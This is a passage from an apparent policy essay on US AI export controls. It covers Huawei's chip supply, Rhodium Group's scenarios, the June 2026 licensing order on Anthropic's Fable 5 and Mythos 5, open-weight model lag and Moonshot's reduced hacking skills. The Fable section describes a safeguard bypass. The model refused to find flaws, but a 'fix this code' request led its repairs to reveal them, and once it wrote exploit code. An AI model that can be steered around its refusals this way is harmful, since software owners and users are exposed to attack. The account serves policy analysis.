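| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips are 910Cs, which use foreign memory. The 910C has a higher rated speed than the 950, so that third provides about 43% of the compute. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted its export, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

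Some of the processors were foreign too. McGuire says in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei chips with Taiwanese processors and Korean memory rely partly on diversion, so Huawei's recent output overstates how far supply has shifted to China.

The memory shortage is pushing up prices. In September, *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than $37,000. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and does 6.75 times as many calculations a second, though the comparison is not exact because the Huawei price is for a complete card. In November, *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Huawei had told some customers to find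 their own HBM.

Other estimates of Huawei's output are lower. In congressional testimony in June 2026, Feith cited the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which put it at 1–2% of all American production, not just Nvidia's.

China's production of AI chips has grown faster than some defenders of the controls expected. In June 2025 the Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated four times that number for Huawei alone. McGuire's main forecast was that Huawei would make 400,000 in 2025 and one million in 2026. He calculated that even if Huawei made twice as many, it would produce only about 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, because Nvidia's chips were improving so quickly.

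Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to rise steeply. In 2026 Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, so it can produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory to fall to 11 times but its advantage in computing per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would still let it produce about 100 times as much compute. More memory alone would therefore not close the gap, because SMIC would still be making Huawei's processors without EUV.

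In Epoch AI's most optimistic case, China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s a year. Nvidia may already be producing the equivalent of nearly 100 million a year in 2028.

### Would Chinese companies choose Chinese chips?

Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better American chips, because China was so short of compute. The government may instead have wanted to keep customers for Huawei. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that a protected home market helps Chinese companies cut costs and pay for research. If the aim was to protect Huawei, Nvidia could not keep the Chinese market even if Washington let it sell every chip it makes.

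Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia chips for training large models when they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but, according to Epoch AI, could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It then went back to using Nvidia chips. Huawei's programming software is years behind Nvidia's, which many researchers already know how to use. More Chinese customers would help Huawei find and fix its problems, so this disadvantage may shrink.

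Running a finished model is easier than training one. Analysts told Tao that Chinese chips could already do much of this work, and that a halt in shipments of Nvidia's H200 was pushing companies that had planned to use it towards domestic chips.

Huawei also tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, as computer buyers did in the 1990s. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips, and any two can communicate at full speed. Huawei's new system links up to 8,192, but data travelling between distant chips must share connections that may be congested. How well it works therefore depends on whether programmers can keep most of the communication between neighbouring chips. Each system also needs so many scarce chips that, even in McGuire's high forecast, Huawei could build only about 600 systems by 2027.

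### Lost customers and new suppliers

The study by Crosignani and colleagues, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the most careful attempt to measure what export controls cost American companies. They used a commercial database to find the American suppliers of 732 Chinese companies, universities and other institutions that the Commerce Department had put on its restricted lists. They then compared those suppliers with American companies of about the same size in the same industry, before and after each listing.

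The suppliers stopped selling to the listed customers, as the government intended. They also dropped other Chinese customers, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers, either at home or in friendly countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell compared with those of similar companies, and banks lent to them on tighter terms.

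The suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than the market would explain. They lost an average of $857 million in market value each, or $130 billion in total. That total reflects what investors expected to lose over many years, so it doesn't measure lost sales.

The listed Chinese companies found new suppliers in China. Their existing suppliers from other countries, which the American rules did not bind, also earned more revenue. This is the clearest statistical evidence that controls move business to other suppliers. But the data don't show whether the new suppliers' products were as good or the quantities sufficient. The sample also ends around the time the AI chip controls began, and covers many industries in which replacements were easier to find.

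Nvidia's position in 2026 is different because it can sell nearly everything it can make. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that while chips are this scarce, each one sold to China is one fewer for American AI companies. Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire, but it can replace most Chinese customers as long as the shortage lasts. The controls will cost Nvidia more if demand falls or if Huawei starts winning customers outside China.

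### Rhodium Group's scenarios

In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimated how the American lead in compute would change under two policies. It compared all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. The first policy would let Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. The second would enforce strict limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for the H200.

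| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renting through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group calculates that strict enforcement would double the American lead over China in compute in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. This implies that, without strict enforcement, about half of China's compute that year would come from American chips that such enforcement would block. That share is close to Grunewald's estimate for smuggled and rented chips.

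By 2030, the gap between China and the United States depends on the output of Chinese factories at least as much as on American policy. With strict enforcement, China would have about 6 units for every 100 American ones if its production grows slowly and 20 if it grows fast.

Whether Chinese chip production grows fast or slowly, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in 2030 than letting Chinese companies rent American chips. Critics would reply that the policy affects how fast production grows, because companies that cannot get American chips will buy Chinese ones. If they are entirely right, and production grows fast under strict enforcement but slowly under renting, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under both policies. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in the years before 2030, while renting would earn American companies more money.

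On these figures, even if supply shifted completely, the American lead in 2030 would be at least as large as under the softer policy. The critics' case is stronger for the years after 2030. If China rented its compute, it would still depend on companies that Washington can order to stop renting to it, but with a fast-growing chip industry it would no longer need American chips and could sell its own to other countries.

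Epoch AI's estimates make slow growth look more likely, although they cover only Huawei. Rhodium Group itself expects that Washington won't fully commit to either policy and that Beijing will pursue self-reliance anyway.

### Are the controls building a Chinese industry?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance, and that the United States would be better off keeping China dependent on American compute. Nvidia would profit from that policy, but evidence supports his first claim. The CSIS report on the limits of chip controls describes Huawei replacing American parts and software in its personal computers, and Alibaba designing a processor on an open standard that American rules do not restrict.

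James Lewis, in *H200*, sees the chip controls as the latest in a series of failed export controls, after those on encryption, satellites, 1990s computers and drones. The United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, which then built its own and now exports them. Lewis expects the chip controls to strengthen China's chip industry in the same way.

These comparisons leave out how hard the product is to make. A dozen programmers could put strong encryption back into Netscape's browser, and European companies already had satellite factories when Congress changed the law. Turkey could build a good drone without anything as difficult as an EUV machine. Lewis himself mentions a control that worked, on components for military jet engines, and explains that it covered both the components and the know-how for making them. Advanced chips have more in common with jet engines than with encryption software.

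The usual reply to Huang is that China was pursuing self-reliance anyway. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and published targets for domestic production in 2015, several years before the United States restricted Huawei. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, claims to lead a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. It also quotes a RAND analyst who expects Chinese governments to keep supporting such industries even if the economy is weak.

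The controls probably did help Huawei find willing customers, though, which government money does not provide. Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to put up with worse chips and unfamiliar software while they could buy from Nvidia. The Soviet gas ministry likewise preferred Western turbines until the embargo made it rely on Soviet ones.

But extra customers don't help Huawei much while it cannot supply its existing ones. The price rises of 2026 suggest that it was short of memory, not demand. The limits on selling chips to China give Chinese chipmakers customers and profits to invest, but the limits on tools and memory keep them from making many more chips. So far the second effect seems larger. That could change quickly if the controls were relaxed to let China buy more tools, or if China made a breakthrough in lithography.

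The United States could accept Huang's argument about demand and still restrict the tools. It would sell China chips, which would take customers from Huawei, but would still stop SMIC from catching up. McGuire objects that China would immediately get an enormous amount of compute. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Little more than 1% of that number had arrived by November.

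Defenders of the controls also argue that even a temporary lead is worth having. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies and so has an interest in the outcome, wants the United States and its allies to protect their lead. It also wants limits on how fast American companies develop AI, which the United States could safely impose only if China slowed down too. According to Rhodium Group, the next few years might matter so much because AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors. If that gives the first country to build such systems a decisive advantage, a few years' delay could be worth far more than the lost sales. If AI improves more gradually, the delay is worth less and the growth of a Chinese rival matters more.

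### Does less compute mean weaker AI?

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in the quality of AI models. Chan, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the best American ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting bottleneck, because developers can get better results from the same hardware by improving their algorithms. It cites DeepSeek, which produced a highly competitive model at low cost despite limited access to chips.

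Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI laboratory Anthropic, gave this view some support in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that were the best in the world at the time.

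Chinese companies would have enough total compute to train one model that takes 10^26 operations. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 32,500 of them could do 10^26 in 90 days. On paper, Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to 27 times that many H100s. The companies would still have to get the chips to work together, which DeepSeek could not do with Huawei's.

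A lead in chips could be worth much less if most AI progress comes from algorithms. McGuire says that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If compute were all that mattered, doubling the American lead in chips from 6 to 12 times would put China about six months further behind. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, guesses that algorithms account for 60–80% of AI progress. If compute accounts for all the rest, a rough calculation suggests that doubling the lead would put China only five to ten weeks further behind.

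But this assumes that Chinese researchers would improve their algorithms just as quickly with half the compute, which is unlikely. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chips matter even more if AI systems do much of the research, since a laboratory with more chips can run more of these systems. A company also needs chips to serve its customers, and Feith notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained about chip shortages.

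Chan blames these shortages on a lack of money as well as on the controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they cannot get the chips. Both could be true, and the spending figures alone can't show how many chips Alibaba would buy if it could get them.

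The November 2026 rule on renting may provide a better test. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Tighter access to chips is only one reason for that forecast, because American companies are also trying to stop Chinese companies from training models on the output of American models.

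## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

Chip controls limit the computing power foreign companies can use to build or run AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and required a licence before foreigners could use two finished AI models made by the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The department withdrew the order after 18 days.

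Both are hosted models. A customer sends a request over the internet, the model runs in a data centre, and the answer comes back. The customer never receives the model weights and so cannot run a copy.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many requests about computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

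The government then learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their paper at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers asked Fable to look for security issues in programs with known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote repairs that also revealed where the flaws were. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

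The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models without a licence, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Most export rules require a seller to know where an item is going and who is buying it, but this order depended on the citizenship of the person using the model. Many people also use a model indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a company's internal tools may automatically send requests to the model on behalf of foreign employees. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic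 would also have had to know the nationality of its customers' staff.

On 26 June the department allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable remained unavailable until 1 July, the day after the department withdrew the whole order.

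*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, work with the government on how to release current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to fix the problem would make the model worse for defenders, and she was at least partly right, because the filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

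### Is using a model an export?

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it needs a licence and requires no public consultation. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but this one covered every foreign national.

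The order cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a section of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that section of the law (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)).

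It is doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The deemed export rule covers only the release of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a request and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology was not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

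In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's position partly plausible. The weights are clearly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees but not its ordinary users. Some of the model's answers might also count as technology if they contained information needed to develop hacking tools that are already export-controlled. To justify barring foreigners from every use of the model, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to block those answers.

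The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, challenging the idea that using a hosted model is an export. Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked the department in a letter whether other public models, including those anyone may download, had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Their question was close to the one in the old foreign availability test.

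### The government's reasons

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). A White House official called the order a last resort (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

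Another reported reason was that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) cautions in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this claim comes from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it.

In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He also said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)).

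Some observers suspected that the June order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth openly celebrated the order. But the government was also cautious with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. It asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners at first, and the company did not release it to the public until 9 July (AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*). The request was not binding, but Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

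### Widely available, but from whom?

On the day of the order, Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the ability described in the Amazon report was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 is also American, so Washington could have restricted it too. If it can do the same thing, the order was inconsistent, but that does not establish foreign availability, which requires a source outside American jurisdiction.

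On 30 June, Anthropic reported that it had tested several models on the flaws in the Amazon report, and that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws as Fable. Every model it tested, including Kimi and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one demonstration of an exploit. If these results are right, a foreign buyer could get this ability without relying on an American company.

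Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. An open letter from about 100 security professionals made the same claim about GPT-5.5 and Kimi, but Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon paper. Their support is good evidence that experts considered this kind of work routine, but weaker evidence about the specific tests. Some support for the comparison with GPT-5.5 predates the dispute. In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that recent security testing had found GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, at finding and exploiting flaws.

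All this concerns what the Amazon researchers got Fable to do, but the order covered everything the two models could do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn flaws into fully autonomous attacks, and that nobody could hand Fable the core of the Linux operating system and ask for all its security bugs. There was probably no foreign equivalent of Mythos at the time. Even in July, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* said that Moonshot's next model probably lacked dangerous hacking abilities.

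So the two sides could both be right about the facts. The Amazon technique exposed only an ordinary ability, but it also showed gaps in Fable's safeguards, which were all that kept the public from using an extraordinary one. Against the government's view, outside testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a general way around them, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

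Hoefer describes a government's choice between restricting only the models that add to what an adversary could already do and restricting any model with a dangerous ability. He thinks the second approach has more merit than critics allow, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread.

### A shirt, a program and a service

Opponents of the order soon brought up the 1990s restrictions on exporting encryption. Moussouris wrote that she felt like printing "fix this code" on a T-shirt and labelling the shirt a munition. As Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’*, she was referring to a T-shirt the cryptographer Adam Back made in 1995, which carried three lines of encryption code and a warning on the back that it was a munition and could not leave the country.

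The code printed on Back's shirt was itself the restricted item, since anyone who typed it in had working encryption. Moussouris's shirt would show only a request to an AI model. A traveller could take the shirt anywhere, but while Fable was switched off, the request would work only on some other model.

Once the encryption program PGP was on foreign computers, no American official could remove it. Anthropic's customers, however, lost access to Fable within hours because none of them had a copy of the model. One company controls a hosted model completely, so licensing suits it better than it suited any program of the 1990s.

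Hosting also weakens Hoefer's argument for acting early, because a government that waits for better evidence can still have a hosted model switched off, which it can't do with published code. Waiting is still risky, because attackers would keep whatever they had already obtained from the model, and a rival laboratory could collect a large number of answers and train its own model on them. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this. If thieves copied the weights, Fable would be as hard to recall as PGP.

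The order resembles the 1990s controls more closely in its effect on Americans. Software companies in the 1990s often sold everyone the weak export version, and Anthropic shut out all its customers because it could not tell which were foreign. Both rules were aimed at foreigners but left Americans less secure. The open letter argued that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders while Chinese models were improving.

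Moussouris also had a more recent precedent, from 2013, when the Wassenaar members agreed to control "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they also covered sharing information about security flaws. She and other experts then spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work.

The order also had defenders outside the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) set out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that an advanced AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control. William Reinsch, who had defended the encryption controls before the Senate in 1999, was torn. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he wrote that strict controls on encryption, satellites and fast computers had pushed buyers towards other suppliers, and that strict controls might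 do so again. But he thought uncontrolled access to AI was dangerous too, and saw no clearly better choice than for the United States to innovate faster.

### Did customers move?

The order showed that the government can cut off foreign access to a hosted model almost immediately, but 18 days was too short to test whether supply would shift abroad. Brokat took about four years to build its position in European banking. Fable had been available for only three days when the order came, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Customers could also still use GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's other models, all of which came from American suppliers.

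Foreign politicians talked about moving away from American technology. The order may have strengthened support for such plans, but it did not start them. The European Commission had announced a plan for technological independence earlier in June, and Canada had published a similar strategy that week. Bracy quotes Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, who warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) proposed steps towards greater European autonomy.

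Some Europeans also thought the reaction went too far. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argued that the order might reflect a legitimate security concern and should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

None of these speeches and proposals identifies a customer who replaced Fable with a foreign model. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found businesses reluctant to rely only on European suppliers if those suppliers seemed more expensive, less capable or slower to improve. SAP, the German software company, wrote in June that running everything on local infrastructure might be "neither feasible nor desirable", and that European companies should focus on adopting AI quickly.

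## AI models that anyone can download

Anthropic could switch Fable off because nobody else had a copy of it. Once the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run the model and train it further, and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

Open-weight models are the closest AI parallel to the encryption software of the 1990s, because people can copy the files at almost no cost. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published one, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, gives its size as 2.78 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. If each takes half a byte, as in a common compressed format, the model fills about 1.4 terabytes and takes roughly three hours to download over a gigabit connection.

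As with encryption, many of the strong products are foreign. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main open-weight releases since 2023. The four from 2023 came from Meta, an American company, and Mistral, a French one, while the four from 2026 are all Chinese. Chinese developers suffered two shocks in late 2022, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). The United States restricted their access to chips, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

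The Chinese government has its own reasons to encourage these releases. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, it sees open models as a hedge against the chip controls, a way to widen the market for Chinese AI chips and a way to spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries.

### What the download leaves out

Twelve programmers could restore strong encryption to Netscape's browser, but training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so only a few companies, all known to their governments, can supply one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models. Such restrictions could shrink the supply of free models.

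Running a large model is also expensive, whereas anyone with a personal computer could run PGP. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 18 of them just to hold Kimi K3, and that copy can serve only a limited number of people at once. Chip controls can therefore limit how much use a country gets from a model that its companies download for free. They have less effect on small models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone.

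The third difference is how quickly models go out of date. Encryption from a 128-bit program released in 1998 still can't be broken by trying every key, but the best AI model of 2024 is now far behind the newest ones. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. This helps a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead much more than one worried about criminals, since an old model can still do everything it could when it came out.

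### Measuring the lag

The usual way to measure how far open models trail closed ones is to find the first closed model that scored as high as the best open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, a combined score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes for comparing models over time. On 3 December the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

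Those 93 days include the time since the release. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Three earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-R1, were between 71 and 130 days behind when they were released.

The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. If the US government had blocked its release, the best model that foreigners could download would still have been Kimi.

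The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and counting back Raschka's 71 days gives the date OpenAI released GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis, which averaged four tests, found that the open model to match GPT-4o was DeepSeek V3, released that December, more than seven months after GPT-4o.

On Epoch AI's own index, open models trailed by an average of 8 points in 2026, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag at three months and 7 points, so its figures don't show open models catching up.

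The organisation METR measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. Using METR's data, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, found that the length of the tasks closed models could complete doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could.

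Mozilla also found that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Such forecasts deserve some suspicion, though. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* also started from a chart of the gap between open and closed models, but on the date it predicted, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

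*How far behind are open models?*, an undated forum post, gives a more pessimistic estimate based on 17 tests. Eight are private, so developers cannot see the questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the post finds a much shorter lag on public tests than on private ones.

| Source | Period or date | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
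| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, using METR's data | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Undated | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Undated | 8–10 months |

All these measurements start when a closed model becomes available to the public. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the real lag is longer.

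Models that anyone can download fairly clearly meet the old legal test of foreign availability, except perhaps on quality. The best one is from a company outside the United States, and they can be copied without limit. A Chinese open model is comparable to an American model from several months ago, but usually not to the newest one.

Price affects whether customers switch to open models. On 1 September the top four models on Artificial Analysis's main index were closed and the next four were open. According to Mozilla, the best open model was three points behind the leader and cost 60% as much to use. Many customers would accept a lower score at that price, but Interconnects' writer and many others still pay for the most intelligent model.

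### Moonshot's hacking score

The gap between downloadable and proprietary models can be uneven. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more late-stage training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

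The *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* post highlights two tests on which K3.1 Pro did much worse than a closed rival. It scored 31.5% to the rival's 65.0% on rebuilding whole programs, and 39.4% to 65.8% on a set of very hard questions from many fields. A foreign customer could therefore replace an American model with K3.1 Pro for some programming work, but would get much worse results on other tasks.

Moonshot deliberately made its new Kimi model worse at hacking. In a statement quoted in the Reuters article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026), the company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks, and tried to preserve the model's general programming skill.

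Moonshot then measured the effect with a test that asks a model to find and exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

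The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, probably because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at finding and exploiting flaws.

Moonshot's restraint also had the weakness of a unilateral control. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too limited can download DeepSeek's model, which is also open and scored higher, or train K3.1 Pro on the kind of material that Moonshot left out.

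In July the White House accused Moonshot, a Chinese company, of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is right, the United States failed to keep its chips from Moonshot, and they helped produce a model that anyone can now download.

### The control on weights in 2025

The US government once made a rule restricting the export of model weights, as part of the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also set quotas for chips. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), the Commerce Department reasoned that sending such a model anywhere outside the United States, even to an ally, made it more likely that China or another country of concern would obtain it.

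The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the threshold for control would rise as open models improved. This was in effect a test of availability, although the open model did not have to be foreign.

If officials had compared test scores, a newly released closed model would have stayed above that line for about four months, the average lag. But the rule judged how powerful models were by their training compute, which has become a poor guide. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters at a time, and training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). To reach 10^26 operations, K3's main training run would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, several times as many as developers have reported for other large open models.

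K3 therefore probably falls below the threshold, though it was among the most capable open models of its year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that were the best in the world, also fall below it. A rule meant for the most dangerous models would have missed many of them.

The control on weights was never enforced, because the US government dropped it with the rest of the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Few companies had much reason to support or oppose it, since those with the best closed models already kept their weights secret and sold access. According to Mozilla, the government debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

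### Distillation

A rival can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This usually costs much less than developing the same abilities independently.

In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 to train smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from an American school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by trial and error, without R1's examples, that model solved 47%.

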